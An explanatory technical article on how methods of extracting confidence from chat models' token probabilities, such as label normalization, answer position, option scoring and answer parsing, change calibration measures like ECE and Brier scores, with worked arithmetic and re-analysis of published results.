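# How extraction choices change token-probability confidence in chat models

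## From next-token probabilities to a confidence score

Token-probability confidence is an estimate of how likely a language model's answer is to be correct, based on the probabilities the model gives to tokens as it generates text. Researchers use these scores to flag answers that a person should check and to study how closely a model's probabilities track whether its answers are correct.

When asked which gas is most abundant in the air, a language model computes the probability that the next piece of text is "B", "Nitrogen" or "The", but it does not directly compute the probability that nitrogen is the correct answer. An evaluator has to build a confidence score from these next-token probabilities, and the choice of method can make the same model look well or badly calibrated on the same questions. This matters most for chat models, because researchers widely believe that the training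 that turns a text predictor into an assistant also worsens its calibration.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model handles text as tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a logit for every token in that vocabulary, which is a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

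p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, its probability is exp(d) times as large.

Suppose a prompt asks which gas is most abundant in Earth's atmosphere, offers the options A oxygen, B nitrogen, C argon and D carbon dioxide, and ends with "Answer:". In this invented example, the model's probabilities for the next token are 0.42 for "B", 0.12 for "A", 0.04 for "D", 0.02 for "C" and 0.40 for all other tokens. The logit of "B" is then about 1.25 above that of "A", since ln(0.42/0.12) ≈ 1.25. The remaining 0.40 is spread over tokens such as "The", "Sure" or "Nitrogen", any of which could begin a good answer. The most probable letter is the correct one, but these probabilities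 don't yet settle how confident the model is.

### Base models, tuned models and the chat template

A base model is trained only to predict the next token. It can still answer questions if the prompt gives it a pattern to continue, such as a few solved questions followed by an unsolved one. A tuned model is a base model that has been trained further on instructions, human preferences or both. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) divides this further training into two stages: fine-tuning on curated pairs of instructions and responses, then learning from which of two responses people preferred. The best-known method for the preference stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

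A chat model is a tuned model that people use in conversation. It normally receives its input in a chat template, the special tokens and role markers that wrap the user's and assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, show the same question with and without the template. Without it, the prompt is a plain document: a line announcing a multiple-choice question, the question, four options and the word "Answer:". With it, the instruction, question and options are in the user's turn, and "Answer:" opens the assistant's turn. In both versions, they read the probabilities of the four option letters immediately after "Answer:".

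### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. He and colleagues give the usual illustration: if a well-calibrated model makes a batch of predictions with confidence 0.8 each, 80% of them should be correct. Formally, for every value p,

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A confidence of 0.42 in "nitrogen" can be judged calibrated or miscalibrated only alongside other answers with similar confidence.

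Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which *VOLTA* (2026) defines as a plot of accuracy as a function of confidence, where departures from the diagonal indicate miscalibration. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Before chat models, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) documented that miscalibration in neural networks could worsen even as their classification error fell.

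Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The evaluator sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. Fifteen answers land in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 with an average confidence of 0.94, and 12 of them are right, so accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.14. The other five land in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 with an average confidence of 0.62, and three are right, which leaves a gap of 0.02. Then

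ECE = (15/20 × 0.14) + (5/20 × 0.02) = 0.105 + 0.005 = 0.11

ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. In this example, ECE equals that difference, 0.11 (average confidence is 0.86 and accuracy is 0.75), because confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins. Small samples inflate ECE. Five answers can only yield an accuracy of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and because the formula takes absolute values, chance gaps in one bin do not cancel those in another.

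A low ECE does not make a confidence score useful. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 has an ECE of zero, yet its scores are no help in telling good answers from bad ones. For this reason many evaluators also compute the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability fᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

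Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

The constant 0.70 model has a Brier score of 0.21. A second model with the same accuracy might assign 0.9 confidence to half its answers and 0.5 to the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.17, which is better because lower scores are better. The Brier score also reflects how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, so a change in the score may come from calibration, from this separation, or from both.

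Computing ECE also involves choices, the most consequential being which predictions to include. He et al. use only the letter with the highest probability for each question. Sanz-Guerrero et al. use all four letters, so each question contributes four predictions, one of them correct. Suppose a model puts all of its probability on one letter every time, an extreme case of polarization, and gets 70 of 100 questions right. If only the top answers are included, its confidence is 1, its accuracy is 0.70 and its ECE is 0.30. If all letters are included, there are 100 predictions at confidence 1, with a gap of 0.30 between confidence and accuracy, and 300 predictions at confidence 0, of which 30 are correct, for a gap of 0.10. The same model's ECE is then (0.25 × 0.30) + (0.75 × 0.10) = 0.15, half the earlier value.

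Evaluators also draw the bins differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten with an equal number of predictions in each. The phrase "10 equal-sized bins" in the paper by He and colleagues could mean either. Kadavath and colleagues also use both ways of counting predictions. Their calibration charts include every option, but their ECE includes only the most likely one, so an ECE calculated from one of the charts would differ from the one they report.

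### The choices between output and reported number

An evaluator who wants a confidence score for the nitrogen question has to settle the following, roughly in this order.

1. How to lay out the prompt. This covers the wording, the order of the options, the number of worked examples and the labels. He and colleagues, for instance, test both "A" and "(A)", and with the second style the opening bracket is a token of its own that comes before the letter.
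2. Whether to apply the chat template and, if so, whether the answer appears in the assistant's turn or the user's.
3. Whether to score the letter or the words. Letter scoring takes the probability of "B", option-text scoring the probability of "Nitrogen". Kadavath and colleagues favor visible lettered options, partly because each answer is then a single token. They also point out that, without the list of options in view, one answer has many possible wordings ("Washington", or "George Washington, the first US president"), and they would not expect calibrated probabilities in that case.
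4. How to treat length, if the score comes from words. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "carbon dioxide" will tend to score lower than "argon" for no better reason than having more of them. Length normalization divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, characters or bytes.
5. Which position to read. The letter may be the first token of the reply, or it may come later, after a phrase such as "The answer is".
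6. Whether to count the tokens that are not answers. The four letters in the example have a total probability of 0.60, their label mass. The raw confidence in nitrogen is 0.42, and the label-normalized confidence is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70.
7. Which temperature to use. Dividing all logits by a number below 1 sharpens the distribution, and dividing by a number above 1 flattens it.
8. Which predictions to include, how to bin them and which metric to publish.

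None of these steps changes the model's weights. ECE therefore measures the model and the procedure together, and a comparison between two models is only as good as the match between their procedures. Item 6 alone can determine whether a model appears well calibrated. If a model produced distributions like the one above for every question and got 70% of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated on its top answers using label-normalized confidence, but would have an ECE of 0.28 using raw confidence.

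### GPT-4 before and after tuning

The claim under test is that tuning damages calibration. The best-known evidence is two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), though newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. Both plots use the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. The tuned model's ECE is 0.074, about ten times as high, and OpenAI concludes in the caption that "post-training hurts calibration significantly". Kadavath and colleagues had already found that Anthropic's RLHF models appeared miscalibrated at first, though a simple temperature adjustment removed much of the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, writing three years after OpenAI's report, still cite the GPT-4 result as established background, and their own tests on open models also suggest that tuning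 damages calibration.

Lost knowledge probably does not explain the drop. OpenAI measured an average accuracy of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the tuned model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams designed for humans. However, those exams are separate from the MMLU subset, and OpenAI does not report either model's accuracy on that subset.

OpenAI discloses little about extraction. According to the caption, the horizontal axis shows bins of the model's confidence, as a log-probability, in each of the A, B, C and D choices for each question, and the vertical axis shows accuracy within each bin. This establishes that OpenAI scored the answer letters, and it suggests that the plot includes all four. OpenAI does not state which questions made up the subset, what the prompt looked like, how many worked examples it contained, whether either model was given a chat template, whether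 the four probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1, or how many bins there were. It is also unclear whether the ECE covers the same predictions as the plot, since the practice of Kadavath and colleagues shows that the two can differ.

The same document describes extraction in more detail for other experiments. For translated versions of MMLU, OpenAI used three worked examples and took the most probable of the A–D continuations. For the exams, it sampled a written explanation at temperature 0.3 and then obtained an answer letter from it. Both procedures produce an accuracy figure, but a reader can't tell from them how OpenAI computed the confidences in the calibration plots.

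Arithmetic can narrow some of the gaps. Suppose that the ECE covers all four letters and that the confidences are raw. One option in four is correct, so overall accuracy is exactly 0.25, and average confidence is a quarter of the average label mass. ECE is at least the difference between those two, so the base model's ECE of 0.007 requires an average label mass of at least 0.97. On these assumptions, the base model was already putting nearly all of its probability on the letters, and rescaling would have changed little. The same bound for the tuned model is only about 0.70, so up to about 0.30 of its probability, on average, could have been on other tokens.

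The tuned model's ECE of 0.074 is also hard to judge. OpenAI gives the base model's accuracy on MMLU as 86.4%. A model with that accuracy that put all its probability on one letter would have an ECE of about 0.07 if all four letters count and about 0.14 if only the top letter does. The tuned model's overconfidence could therefore be close to that extreme or roughly half as large. This comparison assumes that the tuned model's accuracy on the subset was similar, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

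The most important missing detail is probably the chat template. If OpenAI scored the base model on plain text and the tuned model inside a conversation, the two plots differ in format as well as in training, and readers can't tell from the published material how much of the rise from 0.007 to 0.074 is due to each.

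## Whether probability on non-answer tokens is counted

Some evaluators compute ECE from raw confidence and others from label-normalized confidence, but both call the result ECE. For the nitrogen question, where the label mass is 0.60, raw confidence is 0.42 and label-normalized confidence is 0.70.

### What the division changes

Write ℓ* for the chosen letter and L for the set of valid letters. Then

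raw confidence = P(ℓ*)

label-normalized confidence = P(ℓ*) / Σ_{ℓ∈L} P(ℓ)

Every probability here has the same softmax denominator, the sum over the whole vocabulary, and in the second formula it cancels. What remains for "B" is a softmax over four logits:

exp(z_B) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

The logits of "The", "Sure" and "Nitrogen" no longer affect the result. An evaluator gets the same number by excluding every token except the four letters before computing the probabilities, which is called structured or constrained decoding.

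Dividing each letter's probability by the label mass keeps the letters in the same order, so the chosen answer and the accuracy do not change. It never lowers confidence, because label mass never exceeds 1. With four options, the top letter's label-normalized confidence is at least 0.25, whereas its raw confidence can be close to zero. The ranking of questions by confidence can also change. If the top letter on another question has a probability of 0.50 and the label mass is 1, that answer has higher raw confidence than nitrogen (0.50 against 0.42) but lower label-normalized confidence (0.50 against 0.70). A person who checks the least confident answers first would check these two in the opposite order.

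Dividing by the label mass raises confidence, so it tends to lower the ECE of an underconfident model and raise that of an overconfident one. For example, a model might be right on 70% of questions, always give its top letter 90% of the label mass, and always have a label mass of 0.78. Its label-normalized confidence is 0.90, which gives an ECE of 0.20. Its raw confidence is 0.90 × 0.78 ≈ 0.70, which gives an ECE of about zero. The model is overconfident about its answers, but the 22% of probability it puts on other tokens lowers its raw confidence to about its accuracy. A lower ECE therefore does not show that the evaluator chose the better definition of confidence.

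The evaluator also has to decide which tokens belong in L. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) points out that Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space before it, each with its own probability. In the nitrogen example, suppose that 0.10 of the 0.40 probability outside the four letters is on "B" with a space before it. Counting both versions of "B" gives a raw confidence of 0.52, a label mass of 0.70 and a label-normalized confidence of 0.74.

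### Answer uncertainty and format uncertainty

He and colleagues give a way to interpret the two numbers. They separate answer uncertainty, which concerns the option to choose, from format uncertainty, which concerns how to begin the reply. Let x be the prompt, y a reply and F a format, such as "starts with an answer letter". The probability of a reply is a sum over all the formats it could have:

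p(y | x) = Σ_F′ p(y | x, F′) · p(F′ | x)

They then assume that every reply has exactly one format. A reply that starts with a letter is impossible under the format "starts with a sentence", so every term but one is zero:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, F) · p(F | x)

The left factor is the answer part, and the right factor is the format part, which is the total probability of all replies in that format. If the format is "starts with an answer letter" and the evaluator reads only the first token, the format part is the label mass and the answer part is the label-normalized confidence. For nitrogen, 0.42 = 0.70 × 0.60.

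Raw confidence is therefore the probability that the model starts with an answer letter, multiplied by the probability of the chosen letter given that it does. These two factors can't be recovered from the product alone. A model that always starts with a letter and gives "B" 0.42 has the same raw confidence as the model in the example. If both models are calibrated when they do start with a letter, the first is right 42% of the time on such questions and the model in the example is right 70% of the time.

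The assumption of one format per reply holds only roughly for bare letters. "A" is also an English word, so some of its probability may belong to replies such as "A common mistake is ...". Probability on "Nitrogen" supports option B, but label normalization discards it. The answer part describes only what the model would choose if it started with a letter. When the label mass is small, the model rarely starts that way, and it might choose another option after a sentence or two of explanation.

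The bracketed style "(A)" avoids the problem with the word "A". He et al. estimate the format part from the probability of the opening bracket, since replies in other formats almost never start with one. They then include the bracket in the prompt and read the probability of the letter that follows. The bracket largely settles the format, so even the letter's raw probability is close to the answer part.

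### Llama models with and without worked examples

He and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 on models that are now old: Meta's Llama and Llama 2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two families of chat models built on them, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. They used raw confidence throughout. They tested each model zero-shot (no worked examples in the prompt) and five-shot (five examples), and tried both the "A" and the "(A)" style.

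On MMLU, the base models were underconfident in the zero-shot setting with plain letters, and their ECE was high. Their label mass was also low, because they tended not to start a reply with a letter. With five worked examples, label mass rose and ECE fell clearly. With the bracketed style, the zero-shot and five-shot results were much closer in both confidence and ECE. The decomposition predicts this if the answer part was already reasonably calibrated and the worked examples mainly taught the format. The test is indirect, though, because worked examples could also change which answer a model prefers. Dividing the zero-shot probabilities by the label mass and recomputing ECE would have been more direct.

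Every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model, averaged over seven tasks and both styles. With plain-text prompts, the tuned models were overconfident in both styles, with or without worked examples, and usually gave the answer letter immediately. Worked examples changed their format preference but did little to improve their calibration.

Using raw confidence did not cause that overconfidence. Average raw confidence was already above accuracy, and dividing by the label mass could only have raised it. But raw confidence did distort the comparison with the base models. In the zero-shot setting, part of a base model's ECE came from its low probability of starting with a letter, which made the gap between base and tuned models look smaller than it was. On some tasks where the base model was underconfident, the tuned model even had the lower zero-shot ECE, which a reader could take as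 evidence that tuning had improved calibration.

The one exception to the pattern of overconfidence came when He and colleagues rewrote the MMLU questions as a conversation. In the zero-shot setting, the tuned models were then underconfident with plain letters and overconfident with brackets. They report that the models' format preferences in a conversation were quite different from those with plain text. The likely explanation, as for the base models, is that low label mass pulled raw confidence down and the bracket removed the effect. Worked examples improved calibration in both styles, but only to the level the tuned models had already reached with plain text.

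### How far the choice moves ECE

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed ECE both ways from the same outputs. They used five small instruction-tuned models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, Phi, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five datasets under five versions of the prompt, giving 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The datasets cover sentiment, logical relations between sentences, news topics, school science and the ten-option exam questions of MMLU-Pro. In every case, they scored only the predicted answer and used ten equal-width bins.

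On average, ECE differed by 0.149 between the two definitions (95% confidence interval 0.118 to 0.184), about twice the ECE of 0.074 that OpenAI reported for the tuned GPT-4. The median difference was only 0.065, but the difference exceeded 0.20 in 24% of the combinations.

| Version of the prompt | Mean change in ECE | Median | Share above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.135 | 0.028 | 24% |
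| Instruction before the question | 0.085 | 0.056 | 4% |
| Three worked examples | 0.247 | 0.204 | 52% |
| Changed output format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 24% |
| No explicit instruction | 0.107 | 0.047 | 16% |

The largest change came from Mistral-7B-Instruct on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two possible labels, under the changed output format. Its ECE was 0.891 with raw confidence and 0.066 with label-normalized confidence. Mistral classified nearly all the sentences correctly but put most of its first-token probability on tokens other than the labels. This follows from the raw ECE, because an underconfident model can reach 0.891 only if its accuracy is at least 0.891 and its average raw confidence is at most 0.109. The chosen label always has at least half of the total probability on the two labels, so that total averaged no more than about 0.22.

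Worked examples produced the largest differences between the two definitions here, which is surprising because they raised the base models' label mass in the Llama measurements. Higher label mass should bring the definitions together. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that probability spreads over the letters used in the examples and over words that begin an explanation. Only the spread to explanation words can help explain the differences, because probability on other valid letters stays in the denominator when an evaluator normalizes. The probability must have gone to tokens outside the label set, but the published figures don't show which ones.

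The researchers also report how far ECE moved in each combination but, apart from the extreme case, not whether normalization raised or lowered it. Normalization does not make these models well calibrated. On MMLU-Pro, average ECE with label-normalized confidence ranged from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B. Gemma's confidence remained far above its accuracy of about 16% even after normalization removed format uncertainty.

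### Whether the discarded probability means anything

Raw confidence is useful to someone whose software reads only the first token, because it equals the chance that a reply sampled at temperature 1 starts with the answer letter. It might also preserve a sign of doubt that normalization would remove, since a model that rates every option as unlikely to be correct could put some of its probability on "None" or "I".

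Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, started with a version of this idea, that raw probabilities might let a model express general uncertainty. They then measured label mass for base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models (which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer), using four prompts with three worked examples each.

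| End of the prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct Answer:", with instructions | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| "The correct answer is", without instructions | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| "The label of the correct answer choice is", with instructions | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| An opening answer tag, with instructions | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.002 |

Every row used the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain these swings. Raw confidence cannot exceed label mass, so the base models' raw confidence averaged at most 0.24 under the first prompt. A base model with that label mass and an accuracy of 0.70 would have a raw ECE of at least 0.46, however good its answer part was. Under the second prompt, the instruction-tuned models' raw confidence could average at most 0.36. An evaluator who compares base and tuned models on raw confidence could make either group look underconfident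 by changing a few words of the prompt.

Müller and colleagues concluded that raw probabilities give misleading calibration and that normalized ones are meaningful. Their example is Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base under the first prompt, where normalization markedly improved calibration on all the datasets. A base model is the most favorable case for showing this, because base models have the lowest label mass under that prompt. Instruction-tuned models have an average label mass of 0.99, so their average raw and normalized confidence differ by less than 0.01. The near-certainty that the researchers found in many of those models therefore comes from how the models divide probability among the answer labels.

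They call label mass "task comprehension", but that term is too strong, because a model can understand a question and still start its reply with "The". They do have a good reason to check label mass before normalizing. If the letters' probabilities are 0.003, 0.001 and two values near zero, normalization produces a confidence of about 0.75 from differences among tokens the model would hardly ever produce. So they first picked the prompt with the highest average label mass, then forced the models to answer with a letter. Reporting label mass next to the label-normalized ECE would let readers see when this problem is likely. Karmakar and Chatterjee also prefer the normalized form, because it allows comparison across papers and across different numbers of options, and they ask evaluators to report how results change under the other definition for at least a sample of cases.

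### When an interface returns only the top tokens

Normalization requires the probability of every valid letter, but many interfaces return only the most probable tokens. Suppose an interface returns the top five for the nitrogen question: "B" 0.42, "The" 0.20, "A" 0.12, "Sure" 0.08 and "Nitrogen" 0.05. "D" at 0.04 and "C" at 0.02 are missing. The raw confidence is still 0.42, but an evaluator who normalizes over only the returned letters gets 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12) = 0.78 instead of the correct 0.70.

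Leaving out a letter always overstates the confidence, because it makes the denominator too small. The error is limited, because no missing token can be more probable than the last token returned, and the missing tokens together can't have more than the probability left over. In the example, "C" and "D" have at most 0.05 each. Their combined maximum of 0.10 is within the 0.13 left over, so the label mass is at most 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64, and the label-normalized confidence is between 0.66 and 0.78. An evaluator could report this range without querying the model again.

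Normalization is most misleading when only one answer letter is among the returned tokens. That letter's label-normalized confidence is then exactly 1, even if its raw probability is 0.003. This format problem can make a tuned or base model that rarely starts with a letter look extremely overconfident.

If the software returns no answer letter, neither number can be computed. Müller and colleagues had this problem with the base version of Gemma 3 27B. They used vLLM, which returned the top 20 tokens, and those tokens included no answer letter for any of the 25,316 questions under any of the four prompts. The low averages for base models in the table above are therefore partly due to the interface, since one of the six base models contributed only zeros. Structured decoding reduced the number of invalid answers for this model to zero.

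Requesting a longer list of top tokens captures more of the valid labels. Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the top 200 tokens, and the list contained every valid label for 98.0% of the questions on SST-2, 84.0% on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and 78.6% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer letters. The missing labels had little probability. They estimate that the returned labels held more than 96% of the labels' total probability on every dataset. At 96%, a true confidence of 0.70 would be measured as 0.73, an error far too small to explain an average change in ECE of 0.149.

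### Scoring the top answer or every option

After choosing raw or label-normalized confidence, an evaluator must still decide which letters to score. The earlier example of a model that puts all its probability on one letter every time extends to any accuracy and any number of options. Let a be the accuracy, N the number of questions, and K the number of options per question.

If only the top answer counts, all N predictions have a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of a, so

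ECE (top answer) = 1 − a

If every option counts, there are NK predictions. N of them have a confidence of 1, with a gap of 1 − a. The other N(K − 1) have a confidence of 0. Among these are the correct options for the N(1 − a) questions that the model got wrong, so their accuracy, and their gap, is (1 − a)/(K − 1). Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives

ECE (all options) = (1/K)(1 − a) + ((K − 1)/K) · (1 − a)/(K − 1) = 2(1 − a)/K

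With two options, the formulas give the same ECE. Scoring every option instead of only the top answer halves the ECE with four options and divides it by five with the ten options of MMLU-Pro. The same ratio holds for a less extreme model that always gives its top answer confidence c and splits the rest evenly. If its accuracy is a and there are K options, its ECE is |c − a| when only the top answer is scored and 2|c − a|/K when every option is. Real models vary their confidence from question to question, so top answers and runners-up share bins, where their errors can partly cancel, and the ratio is no longer fixed.

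Scoring all options also reduces the effect of low label mass on ECE. The model that gives the nitrogen probabilities on every question had a raw ECE of 0.28 on its top answers. If the label-normalized values of all four letters are calibrated, its raw ECE over all four is (0.28 + 0.08 + 0.027 + 0.013)/4 = 0.10. An all-options ECE can therefore look good even when 40% of the probability is on other tokens.

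### Two results for the same Gemma model

This choice may explain why two papers that share two of their three authors report different ECEs for Gemma 3 4B Instruct, a small chat model from Google, on MMLU. *Mind the Gap* reports about 0.20. A year later, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported 0.38 without the chat template and 0.42 with it. Accuracy was between 57% and 58% in all the runs. The last two columns below show the ECE that a completely polarized model with the same accuracy would have.

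| Run | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Reported Brier score | 1 − a | 2(1 − a)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, letter without space | 0.574 | 0.203 | not given | 0.426 | 0.213 |
| 2025, letter with space | 0.578 | 0.204 | not given | 0.422 | 0.211 |
| 2026, no chat template | 0.570 | 0.384 | 0.381 | 0.431 | 0.215 |
| 2026, chat template | 0.581 | 0.421 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.209 |

The 2025 figures are close to what a polarized model would get if every option counts, and the 2026 figures are close to what it would get if only the top answer counts. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and neither paper offers it. It also contradicts both papers' descriptions of their methods. The formula in *Mind the Gap* uses only the model's confidence in its predicted label, which is the top answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they use the probabilities of all four options.

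For the 2026 paper, the Brier scores allow a stricter check. Add up the four squared errors for one question. If the top letter is correct and has probability f, each wrong letter has at most f and the wrong letters together have at most 1 − f, so their squares add up to at most f(1 − f). The total is then at most (1 − f)² + f(1 − f) = 1 − f, which can't exceed 1. If the top letter is wrong, the total can't exceed 2. The average over all options is therefore at most

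(a · 1 + (1 − a) · 2)/4 = (2 − a)/4

This is 0.358 without the template and 0.355 with it. The reported Brier scores, 0.381 and 0.416, are both higher, so they can't be averages over all four options, whether the probabilities are raw or normalized.

The researchers may instead have added up the four squared errors and divided by the number of questions. But then every wrong answer would contribute at least 0.5, because some wrong letter has at least as much probability as the correct one. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, with an accuracy of 49.5%, would have a Brier score of at least 0.25, but the paper reports 0.197. Scoring only the top answer is the simplest reading that fits, though not perfectly. With the template, the reported ECE of 0.421 is slightly above 1 − a, which is possible only if accuracy exceeded confidence in at least one bin.

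The evidence about *Mind the Gap* is weaker. If the paper scored top answers, as in its formula, an ECE of 0.20 would mean that Gemma's average confidence was around 0.78, and nothing in the paper rules that out. The prompts also differed, since the 2025 prompt told the model to reply strictly with "Answer:" and a letter. But removing the chat template only lowered the 2026 result from 0.42 to 0.38, so it would be odd if a stricter instruction cut it in half. The evaluation code for the two papers would settle the question.

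The sets of questions may also differ. *Mind the Gap* uses the 14,042-question MMLU test set. In the 2026 paper, 15 of the 18 accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285, as they would be if the models were tested on five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The two accuracies for Gemma 3 4B Instruct are among the three exceptions, so they may come from a different set of questions than most of the table.

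A factor of two does not explain the difference between the papers' results for every model. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *Mind the Gap* reports an ECE of about 0.04, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report 0.167 with the chat template. Halving 0.167 gives about 0.083, which is still about twice the *Mind the Gap* figure. Llama's confidence is less polarized than Gemma's, so cancellation within bins could account for some of the remaining gap. A small sample would also inflate the 0.167 figure.

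## Which token is read as the answer

An evaluator computes both raw and label-normalized confidence at a single position, usually the first token of the reply. But a chat model often begins its reply with something other than an answer letter. Asked about the most abundant gas, it may write "Sure! The answer is B" or start by repeating the word "Answer:". On a more sensitive subject, it may decline to answer. The four letters still have probabilities at the first position, and one of them is always the highest, so the evaluator gets an answer and a confidence whether or not the reply contains an answer.

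If a reply's first token is "A", it may be just the English word and not the option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C".

### How often the first token and the reply disagree

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of reading a chat model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The first takes the most probable letter at the first token. In the second, the model writes its reply and a trained classifier identifies the option it chose. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two answers differ. The paper measured it on six models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral.

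On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions about public issues, the rate was 66.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.3% for Llama-2-70B-Chat. Refusals accounted for a good part of the rate, but a considerable share remained without them. Telling the models to start with a single letter lowered the rate for five of the six but did not eliminate the problem for any. Adding a format example that ended in "Answer: C" backfired. Llama-2-70B-Chat's first-token answer was then "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

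In a follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared accuracy on MMLU under the two readings.

| Model | Mismatch rate | First-token accuracy | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Reading the answer from the text requires its own procedure, which has some error. The earlier paper reports a text accuracy of 41.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, two points lower, with the same first-token accuracy.

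The accuracy columns understate how often the two answers differ. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the answers differ on half the questions, but accuracy differs by only 8 points because many mismatches swap one wrong answer for another or cancel out in the total. The mismatch rate matters more for calibration, which depends on individual answers, because each mismatch means that the first-token confidence is for an answer the user doesn't see.

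Reading a later token helps only slightly. Llama 2 models always opened with a space token and Gemma usually with "Answer:", so Wang and colleagues also tried the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma. When they altered the questions, the answers read from these later tokens were slightly more stable than first-token answers, but less stable than the written answers.

Newer models also begin some replies with a token other than an answer letter. Cappelletti and colleagues let instruction-tuned models choose their first token from the whole vocabulary and counted how often it was a valid letter. On MMLU, the share was 85.9% for Qwen-2-7B but only 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers ranked only the letters at that position, Llama's top-ranked letter was correct for 63.1% of the questions. The letter probabilities therefore held a good deal of information about the answer, even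 though Llama usually began with a different token.

### A first-character scorer and step-by-step replies

The reverse error is to let the model write a full reply and then look for the answer in the wrong part of it. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested this on ARC-Challenge with their five small instruction-tuned models. One of their prompts told the models to think step by step and put the letter on the last line. Their scorer first checked the opening character, which was usually the start of a word such as "The", "Looking" or "Let". Its fallback, searching for a letter alone on a line, usually failed because the models put the answer inside a sentence.

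They then scored the same replies in two other ways. The first method searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" followed by a letter. The second appended "Final answer:" to the model's reasoning and forced the model to produce one of the four letters.

| Model | Mean of the other four prompts | First character | Text search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
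| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |
| Mean | 0.796 | 0.142 | 0.755 | 0.808 |

With the first-character scorer, accuracy fell by 72% to 88% relative to the other prompts, and every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The text search recovered 93.8% of the loss on average, and the forced letter recovered 102.7%. Recovery can exceed 100% because the comparison is with different prompts, and Phi and Gemma did better when they reasoned first. The two methods gave clearly different results only for Qwen. Some of its replies repeated "B. B. B." until they hit the length limit, and the text search picked up one of those letters.

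Errors of this kind corrupt ECE without changing a single probability, because ECE compares each confidence with a verdict of right or wrong and the scorer supplies the verdict. Take a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy a, and a scorer that rejects a share m of its correct answers, equally at every level of confidence. Accuracy in each bin drops from acc to (1 − m) · acc while confidence stays where it was, so

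ECE = m · a

In the table's averages, true accuracy is 0.808 and scored accuracy is 0.142, so m · a is about 0.67. Even perfectly calibrated confidences would therefore get an ECE of about 0.67, which is among the worst in the literature.

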